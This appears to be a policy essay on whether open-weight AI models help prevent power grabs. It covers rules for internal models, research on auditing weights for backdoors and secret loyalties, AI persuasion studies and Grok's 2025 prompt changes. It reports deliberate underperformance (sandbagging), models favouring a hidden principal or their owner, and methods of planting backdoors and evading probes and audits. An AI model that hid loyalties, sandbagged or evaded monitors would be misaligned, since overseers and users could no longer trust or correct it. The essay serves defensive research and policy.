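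Competition from open models also gives laboratories a reason to release their models sooner. A company can charge a high price only until cheaper models are nearly as good, so each month of delay costs it money. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days, and Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $10 for Fable 5.1. The price cut looks like a response to competition, though perhaps as much from closed rivals as from open ones.

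Open models also weaken the safety argument for holding a model back. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in hacking within about five months, and Anthropic's restrictions could then no longer keep that ability from criminals. A laboratory gains less by refusing to sell its model if it expects an open equivalent soon.

Stix and colleagues give the main reasons to expect the opposite. Automating AI researchers might be worth far more to a company than selling access to its model. If the first company to build AI as capable as people could take most of the market, it would also have good reason to keep competitors from using its best model.

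Strong open models add to both reasons for keeping a model internal. They lower the price of whatever a laboratory sells, but not the value of a better model for its own research. Their developers can also distil a closed model once it is on sale, so releasing it helps the laboratory's competitors. Some companies would keep models internal even without this pressure. Safe Superintelligence, which a co-founder of OpenAI helped to start, plans to make a safe superintelligence its only product, so it will probably keep every earlier model to itself.

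So far laboratories have mostly held models back for safety reasons. Mills reports a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to keep future frontier models internal for good and offer outsiders only products for particular uses, such as business or science. This might stop criminals from using the models, but it would also give the companies permanent exclusive access to them. Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Neither company has decided whether to do this, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the report appeared.

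For now, open models probably speed up laboratories' releases more than they delay them, because laboratories still need the income from sales. This could change once a laboratory gains more from using a model for its own research than from selling it. Open weights would then be least able to narrow the gap between internal and public models when insiders had the most to gain from it.

### Which rules cover internal models

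Governments can deal with the gap more directly by requiring companies to report on unreleased models. Kwon and Casper point out that officials need information to know what to ask for, but companies would provide it only if the law required them to. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, but no AI law gives officials anything similar.

| Measure | Does it cover internal use? | Is it binding? |
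|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, explicitly | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, explicitly | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Partly, but the extent is unsettled | The Act is binding; companies choose whether to sign the Code |
| White House accord of September 2026 | It could, through internal controls and outside auditors | No |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Yes, if the company shows them its internal models | No, only company pledges |

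California and New York both require large developers to summarise the catastrophic risks from internal use every quarter. Companies must report a safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Neither law includes an independent check on the summaries' accuracy, and neither defines how "extensively" a company must use a model before some of the duties apply. The reports go to state authorities, which do not answer to the president. That could matter if the White House were working with the laboratory, although the summaries are confidential and state officials might not understand them.

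Whether the EU's AI Act covers models used only internally depends on how courts and regulators read it. Stix and colleagues argue that it does, because the Act applies to systems a company puts into service "for own use". But the Act also exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research, and laboratories could claim that exemption for models that help build other models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says the question is unresolved. Under the Code of Practice, companies must provide detailed reports on models they put on the market, including how they have used those models in development. For a model used only internally, officials mainly get the company's general safety plan.

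A company could probably comply with all these rules without disclosing that only three people may use its strongest model. Charnock and colleagues say neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what companies must disclose about internal use. They propose that each company report how many employees have access to its internal models, how senior those employees are, which uses it forbids, how much of its computing goes to internal models, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies would send sensitive details only to regulators and trusted auditors. They would also report how their internal models score on standard tests, after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

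These disclosures would help against a power grab because the figures would show an unusual concentration of access. But a chief executive who wanted to hide it could falsify the report, and only someone inside the company could discover this.

Employees are the most likely people to report risks, and California protects certain employees who do. According to Kwon and Casper, New York's law has no such protection. Stix and colleagues recommend that each company also have a team that supervises internal use and a board that approves it. These would catch careless or ambitious employees, but a chief executive who appointed the members might overrule or replace them. Forethought therefore recommends security measures that even senior executives cannot bypass.

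President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it has no legal force. Trump said he would choose someone to oversee it, so even if the companies keep their promises, it offers little protection against a president who wants to use their models himself.

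Embedded evaluators, who work inside a laboratory but for an independent organisation, would be the closest equivalent to nuclear inspectors. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them in September, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In an earlier exercise, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which suggests that embedded evaluators could find problems that staff miss. The companies still decide what evaluators may see and could end the arrangement. METR has also reviewed Anthropic, but only a redacted version of its report is public.

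An evaluator would protect against a power grab only if they could see who was using the strongest model and for what, and could take their concerns to people the executive did not control. This safeguard also requires one company to be in charge of the model. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that once the weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

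## Searching published weights for hidden loyalties

Once thousands of people have copies of a model, nobody can supervise everyone who has a copy, but any of them can examine the model. Supporters of open weights expect these people to find a secret loyalty before a ministry or an army relies on the model. Their chances depend on how well the loyalty is hidden, how much of the model's history they can see, and whether the model they examined is the one in use.

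### From trigger phrases to loyalties

A backdoor ties a fixed response to a fixed trigger. An attacker might train a coding model to write secure programs until a certain phrase appears in the files, and to leave security holes after that. A secret loyalty is broader, because it makes a model serve its principal by whatever means the situation offers, including ones nobody thought of during training. A military AI adviser with a backdoor might fail when someone sends a code word, while one with a secret loyalty might give slightly worse advice to every officer likely to oppose its principal, without any signal from the principal.

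*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes a spectrum from fixed-trigger backdoors to full secret loyalties. Between them are narrow loyalties, in which a model favours its principal only in certain circumstances. In *AI Integrity* (2026), Banerjee and Aarne start their range with general political bias, which they consider the easiest to detect because it shows up whenever someone asks about politics. They consider a full loyalty the hardest to detect. They think today's models aren't intelligent or independent enough to scheme for anyone, though later ones may be. Attackers could then plant a loyalty with the same methods that now produce a bias or a backdoor.

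Someone outside the developer could also compromise a model. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek used the text to train R1, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. In experiments by Anthropic researchers, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An honest developer could therefore unknowingly publish a compromised model. But outsiders cannot control which of their documents a developer uses, and Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether outsiders could plant anything as precise as a loyalty. Insiders are better placed to do so, especially executives, who can often override security controls and justify unusual access.

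A loyal model could also influence its successor through the training data and code that it writes. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models with two such habits. One habit is inserting hidden messages into text only when the model appears to be writing training data. The other is adding flaws to reward functions, the code that scores a model's behaviour during training. Lamerton and Roger also cite research in which one model's traits passed to another through innocent-looking data. If that works between unrelated models, developers who distil a closed model's answers could copy its loyalties along with its skills.

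### What each kind of access allows

| What the auditor can see | What the auditor can do | Does an open-weight release provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | Question it in many ways and compare its answers | Yes, and the developer cannot limit or record the questions |
| Weights and internal activity | Look for signs of deception or a trigger, and train the model further | Yes |
| An earlier or related model | Find out what later training changed | Sometimes |
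| Training data and code | Search for the examples that planted the loyalty | Rarely |
| The system in use | Check that it runs the model the auditor examined | No |

### Questioning the model

Lamerton and Roger trained the Chinese open model Qwen 2.5, in versions with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician in narrow circumstances. In test conversations that met those circumstances, each version did so about 70% of the time. With a different politician in his place, each version showed the same favouritism at most once in 100 conversations. In ordinary conversations, the models behaved almost exactly like the originals.

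The researchers then tried to detect the loyalty with five techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the first words of its answer for it
- writing the first words of a private scratchpad in which it planned its answer
- having it continue plain text outside the chat format
- letting it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own

The auditors collected 30 answers from each model for each technique. When they knew only that models can have hidden objectives or secret loyalties, the detection rate was 0% for every technique and every model, and it stayed at 0% when they also knew the circumstances that activated the loyalty. When they knew which politician the model was loyal to, but not the circumstances, the rate rose to 17% at most. An automated auditing agent called Petri, which holds longer conversations, could not reliably tell the loyal models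 from the originals until it knew both the politician and the circumstances.

The 17% figure is the share of answers that revealed the loyalty, five out of 30, so an auditor who suspected the right politician and kept asking would probably have seen it. An auditor worried about a power grab has some obvious suspects, such as the developer's chief executive or the head of state. But when the researchers mixed the loyal training examples with more ordinary data, at most one answer in 30 revealed anything. They also knew the truth when they sorted real signs of loyalty from false alarms, and a real auditor would not know it.

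Auditors could try every likely combination of principal and circumstances, but the number of conversations grows quickly. With 100 possible principals, 100 possible circumstances and 20 conversations for each pair, they would need 200,000 conversations per model. Open weights make it easier to divide this work among many groups, and nobody can cut off their access to the model. But the search can only find a hidden loyalty if the right pair is among those tested.

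Lamerton and Roger tested only what the models wrote, so their results do not measure how much access to the weights would add. They suggest that methods using the model's internals may work better.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Each layer of a neural network passes a long list of numbers to the next. Anyone with the weights can record these numbers while the model processes or generates text. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that sorts this activity into categories such as honest and deceptive. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activity into thousands of separate features, many of which match recognisable concepts.

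A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues is an encouraging precedent. A red team trained a hidden objective into a model. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three succeeded. According to Lamerton and Roger, sparse autoencoders could recover such objectives, while direct questions never did under realistic conditions. The objective in the Marks experiment was to exploit flaws in the training reward rather than to serve a person.

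Newer methods work well on fixed triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes could recognise when a "sleeper agent" model was about to misbehave. Given one input that set off the hidden behaviour and one that did not, the probes picked out the triggering input more than 99% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French institute Inria, reports a similarly clear separation in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch languages after a trigger. But the researchers already knew the trigger, so they showed where it acts inside a model, not how to find an unknown one.

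Two other methods look for unknown triggers. A Microsoft scanner tries to make a model reproduce the malicious examples it memorised, then works out which words they share. In one test, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models that had learned to write insecure code. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses only the weights, without running the model, and can often rank one word or word fragment of the trigger first among tens of thousands of candidates. But the paper also reports that an attacker who knows the test can remove the pattern it detects during training without weakening the backdoor.

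A loyalty has no fixed phrase for these methods to find, and a loyal model may not even look deceptive. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two equally hostile models, one that hides its hostility and one that has learned to justify it as right. In the layers where they worked best, probes for lying flagged the first model 96% of the time and the second 21% of the time, which was less often than they flagged the harmless original model (33%). Someone planting a loyalty could train a model to regard obedience to the principal as its duty, and a probe for lying might then find nothing.

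Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether access to a model's internals helps to find hidden behaviours. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each and not to disclose it. One of the behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58% by using a helper model to write many varied text openings, which the model being tested continued outside the chat format.

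Tools that read internal activity did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the strongest training against confession, they made the investigator slightly worse. Part of the problem was that the investigator sometimes followed false leads or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence, so a better investigator might gain more from the tools. The implanted behaviours may have been unusually easy to find, because narrow extra training tends to leave clear traces.

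The results still support access to the weights, because in practice the best tool also relied on that access. The tool needs full control of the text that goes into the model. Anyone who runs an open model has that control, while a customer of a closed service has only as much as the developer allows.

Open weights also let auditors train a model further. This matters if a model uses its full ability only for its principal, as in one of Forethought's scenarios. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors can catch models that deliberately do badly on tests. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid their ability unless the prompt contained a password. After 160 hours of using questioning and probes, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two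 correctly.

Training was much better at restoring the hidden ability than at proving that someone had hidden it. Training on a single correct example of a task brought out the full performance of both deceptive models, but it sometimes improved the honest ones too. This may be enough for people trying to resist a power grab, because they would have the ability that the principal had tried to keep for himself, even if they couldn't prove it. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a simple password may be easier to unlock than models that hide their ability in other ways.

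### Comparing models, and what researchers found in Chinese ones

An auditor who has a related model can look for differences instead of guessing what is wrong. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with the suspect model and a public model they assume to be clean. They train the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect's. Then they give both models new prompts and measure the remaining difference, layer by layer:

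s(x) = Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here h is the list of numbers that a layer produces for the prompt x, and the sum runs over all layers. The clean model has learned the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because none of the training prompts triggered it. A large score therefore means that the suspect behaves unusually on that subject.

The score was high for the triggers of all eight backdoored models in the study, and often for related subjects too. One model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely concerned Harry Potter scored about three standard deviations above normal, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have known to investigate that subject. When the researchers trained the model to evade the test, its backdoor worked less than half the time. They tried this evasion on only one backdoor,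 and all their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. An arbitrary password would be hard to find with this method because it has no related subjects.

Haselhorst and colleagues also examined two Chinese models as their developers released them. Prompts on subjects sensitive in China scored about four standard deviations above normal for Qwen2.5-7B. The signal for DeepSeek-7B was so weak that none of the relevant groups of prompts ranked among the ten most suspicious. The researchers stress that their comparison cannot show whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose.

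Other researchers found clearer signs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares a Qwen model with Meta's Llama. It identifies an internal feature found only in Qwen that controls censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and one found only in Llama that controls agreement with American exceptionalism. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), people reviewed 128 answers that four models gave to politically sensitive questions in Chinese. They judged that 94% of Qwen's answers and 78% of DeepSeek's were framed as party propaganda. The study traced this framing to signals inside the models and changed the answers by removing those signals.

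These studies show that outsiders can use published weights to find political influence and partly explain how it works, without help from the developer. But a user can notice this influence just by asking about the Tiananmen Square killings in Chinese. Someone planning a power grab would want a hidden loyalty to appear much less often. Finding no such loyalty in Qwen or DeepSeek is weak evidence that none exists, since the methods work best on hidden behaviour that researchers planted themselves.

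Comparison could be more useful when a government adapts an open model for its own work. The original is public, so if the government handed over its adapted version, an auditor could see what the training had changed. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an AI agent compared a model's activity before and after extra training. The agent identified the subject of the training much more accurately than auditors who only questioned the model.

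### Searching the training data

Inspecting the training data worked best in Lamerton and Roger's study. They had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. The table shows how many of the conversations with the highest rating came from the data that planted the loyalty.

| Share of the data that planted the loyalty | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, planted | Innocent |
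|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

These numbers are very small, but even one correct alarm would justify an investigation. The monitor did not depend on guessing the politician or the circumstances, because the examples contained the bad behaviour.

The number of innocent conversations with a top rating stayed at two, or about 2% of those in the sample. The first stage of training uses enormous text collections. If an attacker planted 250 documents in a collection of a billion, a monitor with the same error rate would flag about 20 million innocent ones. Later training, where an insider would probably work, uses much smaller sets of examples that developers usually keep private. In a set of 100,000 conversations, the monitor would raise about 2,000 false alarms, which a small team could read.

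Developers who publish a model's weights usually don't publish its training data. A few do, such as the Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. Anyone can repeat the study's most successful test on fully open models like this one. But these models are much less capable than the leading open-weight models, so an institution may have to choose between the model it can check best and the model that performs best.

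Publishing the training data would not rule out a hidden loyalty either. Banerjee and Aarne describe a method of planting harmful behaviour that got past an AI judge even when researchers told the judge exactly how the attack worked. A dishonest developer could also leave the incriminating examples out of the published data. Outsiders could check for this by training the model again from that data, but doing so would cost roughly as much as the original training, and the retrained model would not match the original exactly unless the developer had recorded every random choice.

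### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that accepts or refuses loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application to get the decision it wants.

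They proved two main results, which differ in what the bank can see:

| | The bank can only query the classifier | The bank has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Two simple kinds, random Fourier feature models and random networks with one hidden layer |
| Cryptographic or mathematical assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems are hard for every efficient algorithm, including continuous learning with errors (for the first kind) and sparse principal component analysis (for the second) |
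| What follows | Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ | Nobody can feasibly tell a backdoored model from one that the company trained honestly |

Experts widely believe the assumptions, and everyday internet security depends on digital signatures. "Feasibly" means with any computation whose running time grows moderately with the size of the problem, so better auditing software would not help.

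The difference between the columns supports giving auditors the weights. A skilled opponent can hide a backdoor in any classifier so that auditors who see only its answers cannot find it. When auditors have the weights, the proof that detection can fail covers only two simple kinds of model, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not extend it to the deep networks behind today's language models. It is still unknown whether auditors with the weights can find every backdoor in a large language model.

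Kaneko (2026), *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more hopeful result for backdoors that attackers plant only by choosing how to label the training examples. If such training can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender can use the same training to recognise it too. The defender needs the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but had a trigger the defender could not learn to recognise.

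Both conditions limit how reassuring this result is. Someone looking for an unknown trigger usually has no labelled examples of it. The proof also excludes attackers who alter the weights directly or interfere with the random choices in training, as Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box results require. The people who run a laboratory can do either, unlike outsiders who plant text on the internet. Kaneko's result is therefore more useful against foreign saboteurs than against the chief executive in Forethought's scenario.

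Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier must assume it could have a backdoor. A ministry could therefore limit what any one model can do alone and have a model from another supplier check its work. Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring models during use, because developers may never be certain that a model is clean.

### Whether the audited model is the one in use

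Even a perfect audit of a published model cannot show whether a different model used by an army has hidden loyalties. A company might publish a model without hidden loyalties and sell the government one that has them. A government might download the published model and train a loyalty into its own copy, or leave the weights alone and put the loyalty into the model's standing instructions or the software that decides which requests reach it.

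A short code called a hash can reveal the simplest kind of substitution. Software calculates the hash from a weights file, and any change to the file produces a different hash. Auditors could publish the hash of the file they examined, and the ministry's staff could compare it with the hash of their own file. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such checks, together with digital signatures at each stage of development, to guard against attackers who swap one model for another. But operators often compress a model to run it on fewer chips, and compression changes the hash. Auditors would have to examine the compressed version too, or repeat the compression and check that they get the same file.

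This protects an honest ministry from a dishonest supplier, but staff at a dishonest ministry could deceive the public by reporting the right code while running something else. Remote attestation could help. A chip with this feature records which software and weights it has loaded and signs the record with a key that the manufacturer built in. A court or a parliamentary inspector could then check the signature without relying on the ministry's word. Inspectors would still have to trust the manufacturer, and the record would include the standing instructions only if the system's designers had provided for that. A general could also avoid the check by using servers that the inspectors didn't know about.

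Outsiders could also test a service by comparing its answers with those of their own copy of the published model. If the service shows the probability of each word, they might detect even small changes to the weights, though differences in chips and software also affect the probabilities slightly. If it returns only text, they could easily miss a narrow loyalty. For example, Lamerton and Roger's three main models predicted the words of ordinary conversations almost exactly as the originals did.

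### Confidential access for auditors

Trusted auditors could get most of these kinds of access without publication. Under a confidentiality agreement, a developer could show them its weights, training data, code and internal models, and a ministry could let them inspect the system it runs. Unlike an open-weight release, this would include the training data, which made the most difference in Lamerton and Roger's study, and models that the developer will never publish. It would also keep dangerous capabilities away from the public.

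As with other forms of trusted access, the people under investigation may control who gets it. A chief executive could choose friendly auditors or show auditors a clean set of data. Laws that require audits would make this harder, as long as a court or legislature chose the auditors. A head of state who controlled security clearances could still keep auditors away from military systems.

Published weights let people investigate without anyone's permission, and they also allow more varied searches. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, different tools found different behaviours. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Ordinary questioning almost always missed this, and none of the tools that read the model's internal activity found it. A tool that had the model write the user's messages found it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model. Hundreds of independent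 researchers would probably try more approaches than a single contracted team, which might not think of the right one.

Researchers can also re-examine published weights years later with better methods. Finding a hidden loyalty in an old model would cast doubt on every later model from the same developer. The discovery might come too late to stop the people who planted the loyalty, but they would have to consider the risk of exposure before publishing. They could avoid that risk by keeping the loyal model private, and then only auditors with access to the system in use would have a chance of finding the loyalty in time.

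## AI advisors that run on the user's own machine

Customers cannot search a company's private models for hidden loyalties, but they can put some of their questions to a model they run themselves instead. This would matter most in a country where nearly everyone asked the same few assistants about news, law and politics. Whoever controlled those assistants would have great influence over what people believed, a condition called epistemic capture.

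Biased AI advice could help a slow takeover along without any visible force. Suppose a president wants to postpone an election, and the country's main assistants secretly favour him. People who ask about the relevant bill get an accurate summary that leaves out the clause on postponement. A union organiser learns that a strike would probably be illegal, but not that the law has an exception. Opposition volunteers are told that their candidate has little chance. This is harder to notice than the closure of a newspaper, because each answer reaches one person in private and looks like ordinary advice.

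The influence would grow once assistants acted for people as well as answering their questions. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect AI agents to take over most of what people now do on the internet. They think large internet companies will, by default, control these agents and design them to serve the companies' interests. Such an agent would choose what its user reads and how to present it, and could refuse to do things the company disapproved of. After a few years it would also have so much information about its user that any replacement would seem much worse.

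### How persuasive AI is

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports British experiments with 76,977 adults on how far a conversation with AI can change political opinions. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models instructed to change their mind, and rated it again. The researchers measured the effect in points on this scale, relative to people who had no such conversation.

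Larger models were only slightly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for a tenfold increase in training computation. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving models personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average.

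A group without the largest models can still have persuasive ones. In one study, researchers raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, at least matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama wrote 12 or more replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade best. But the second model was a specially trained GPT-4o, so the method still relied on a closed model run by OpenAI.

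The next experiments compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had participants discuss one of ten British policies by text, without telling them whether their partner was a person or a machine. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. Most returned for a second round after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

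| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Extra points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It replied with an average of 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

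The researchers also tested whether AI could change what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers checked after about four and a half months. One conversation is therefore far from enough to capture a country. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long.

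These limits are weaker for a company that runs people's everyday assistant, because its users come back voluntarily and it can repeat a message for years. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that equal access to persuasive AI would not remove the danger. If both sides in an election used the same closed model, the model's supplier could still decide which positions it argues for.

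### Grok in 2025

The owner of an assistant can change it for everyone at once. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. For several hours, Grok answered unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player and one about a picture of a dog, with claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk had promoted such claims himself. xAI called the change unauthorised and reversed it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's statement that its review process for such changes "was circumvented".

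xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts, but these are only one way to influence a model. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) recounts an earlier episode, in February, when instructions shielded Musk and Donald Trump from the charge of spreading disinformation. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee and removed them. In April Grok still avoided its old criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training could explain this, and a published prompt would not reveal it.

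In July, Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk said he would "fix that by morning". According to the public radio station WUSF (2025), the answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns. The New York Times later asked Grok 41 survey questions under its successive system prompts. FlowingData's summary, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), reports that by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. Musk's control over Grok's politics was evidently imprecise. xAI also withdrew one instruction that month after Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler".

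An assistant can favour its owner even when nobody tells it to. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it searched X for Musk's views. xAI said the model had inferred it should agree with the company or Musk (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025).

None of this amounted to a power grab, and users noticed the May change within hours because it was so clumsy. A careful owner would change fewer answers by smaller amounts. The Times could reconstruct Grok's earlier behaviour only because it had the old prompts and xAI sold direct access to the model. An owner trying to hide its changes could withhold both.

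### How a local advisor would get in the way

None of these changes would have affected someone running an open model at home, because the weights stay fixed and the user writes the standing instructions. The developer could change the advice only by persuading people to install a new version, and a suspicious user could keep the old one and ask both the same questions.

Conversations with a local model also stay on the user's machine. Judging by the small effect of personal information in the 2025 experiments, this would do little to make people harder to persuade. The main benefit is that a government cannot search the logs to find out who has asked about organising a strike. Web searches would still reveal some of this. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* that he keeps reference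 material on his own disk, partly so that search engines collect less information about him.

The user can also choose among models from different makers and ask one to check another. Suppose an American and a Chinese model each had a 10% chance of leaving an important clause out of their summary of a bill. If their mistakes were independent, both would omit it only 1% of the time. The real chance would be higher, because developers train on similar texts and sometimes on the output of each other's models. A disagreement between the two would give the user a reason to read the bill, though it would not show which summary was right.

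Kapoor and colleagues want to extend this protection to AI that acts for its user as well as answering questions. They propose "agent advocates", which would represent only their user and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. An advocate could read several social networks and collect what matters to its user, without the advertising or tracking. It could also compare sellers or news sources that a platform would prefer to keep apart.

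They think advocates probably need open weights, because a small company that built an advocate on a closed model would depend on a supplier that might change its strategy. They also want governments to fund public models and computing power, and want regulators to stop large platforms from blocking outside agents.

A local advisor might also help users cope with the amount of text a persuasive AI can produce. It could condense a persuader's 300-word reply into a few main claims and look for evidence against each. Neither set of persuasion experiments gave participants their own assistant, so it is unknown how much this would help.

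### What people can run at home

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, then costing less than $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers of small models often tune them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

Buterin tried two sizes of the Chinese open model Qwen 3.5 on three machines. The table shows how many tokens each produced per second.

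| Machine | 35 billion parameters | 122 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an Nvidia 5090 card (24 GB of memory) | 90 | Does not fit |
| Laptop with an AMD chip (128 GB) | 51 | 18 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop computer (128 GB) | 60 | 22 |

Memory is the main constraint. Compressed to four bits (half a byte) per parameter, the smaller model takes up about 17.5 GB and the larger one 61 GB, so only the smaller would fit on the 24 GB card. Buterin finds anything below 50 tokens a second too slow to be worth using, which rules out the larger model on all three machines.

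He finds local models already good enough to transcribe, summarise, translate and correct text, even on weaker laptops. They are much worse at unfamiliar problems. The 35-billion-parameter model wrote a simple game at the first attempt, but it failed at a difficult cryptographic programming task, which he eventually gave to Claude. It also gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km; the real distance is 2,768 km. A journalist could probably use such a model to summarise a decree, but should not rely on it alone to judge whether the decree was constitutional.

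For harder questions, Buterin would leave the local model in charge and let it consult a stronger remote one. The local model would remove private details first and reveal as little as possible about the user. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford prototype that would help protect the user's privacy by extending confidential computing from the user's device to the chip in the cloud. Buterin also favours chips that support confidential computing, but warns that people regularly find ways to break their protection.

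The gap between local and hosted assistants may narrow. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that a model running on a single consumer graphics card would match GLM 5.2 in about 18 months. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to investigate the July attack, so if the forecast is right, small organisations could do similar work without a server. Hosted assistants would also have improved by then.

### Where local advisors fall short

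A model run locally keeps its maker's slant, as the party propaganda in Qwen's and DeepSeek's answers in Chinese showed. Kapoor and colleagues expect Chinese models to keep following the Communist Party's rules, and note that users can get around the censorship for now but may not always be able to. Users may also fail to notice a slant. Buterin worries about deliberate backdoors as well. Still, the slant in a published model file is the same for every user and does not change, so critics can document it and the maker cannot adjust it during a crisis.

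Hosted systems will usually have stronger models, and their owners may have better ways to train them to persuade. Local advisors are fast enough, since Buterin's laptop could generate a 294-word reply in under five seconds, but accuracy is a more serious weakness. Among the models that Hackenburg's team trained in the same way in 2025, larger ones were reliably more accurate. A small advisor checking 37 claims would get some wrong, and its user would probably not notice, just as participants in the 2026 experiments failed to notice false claims.

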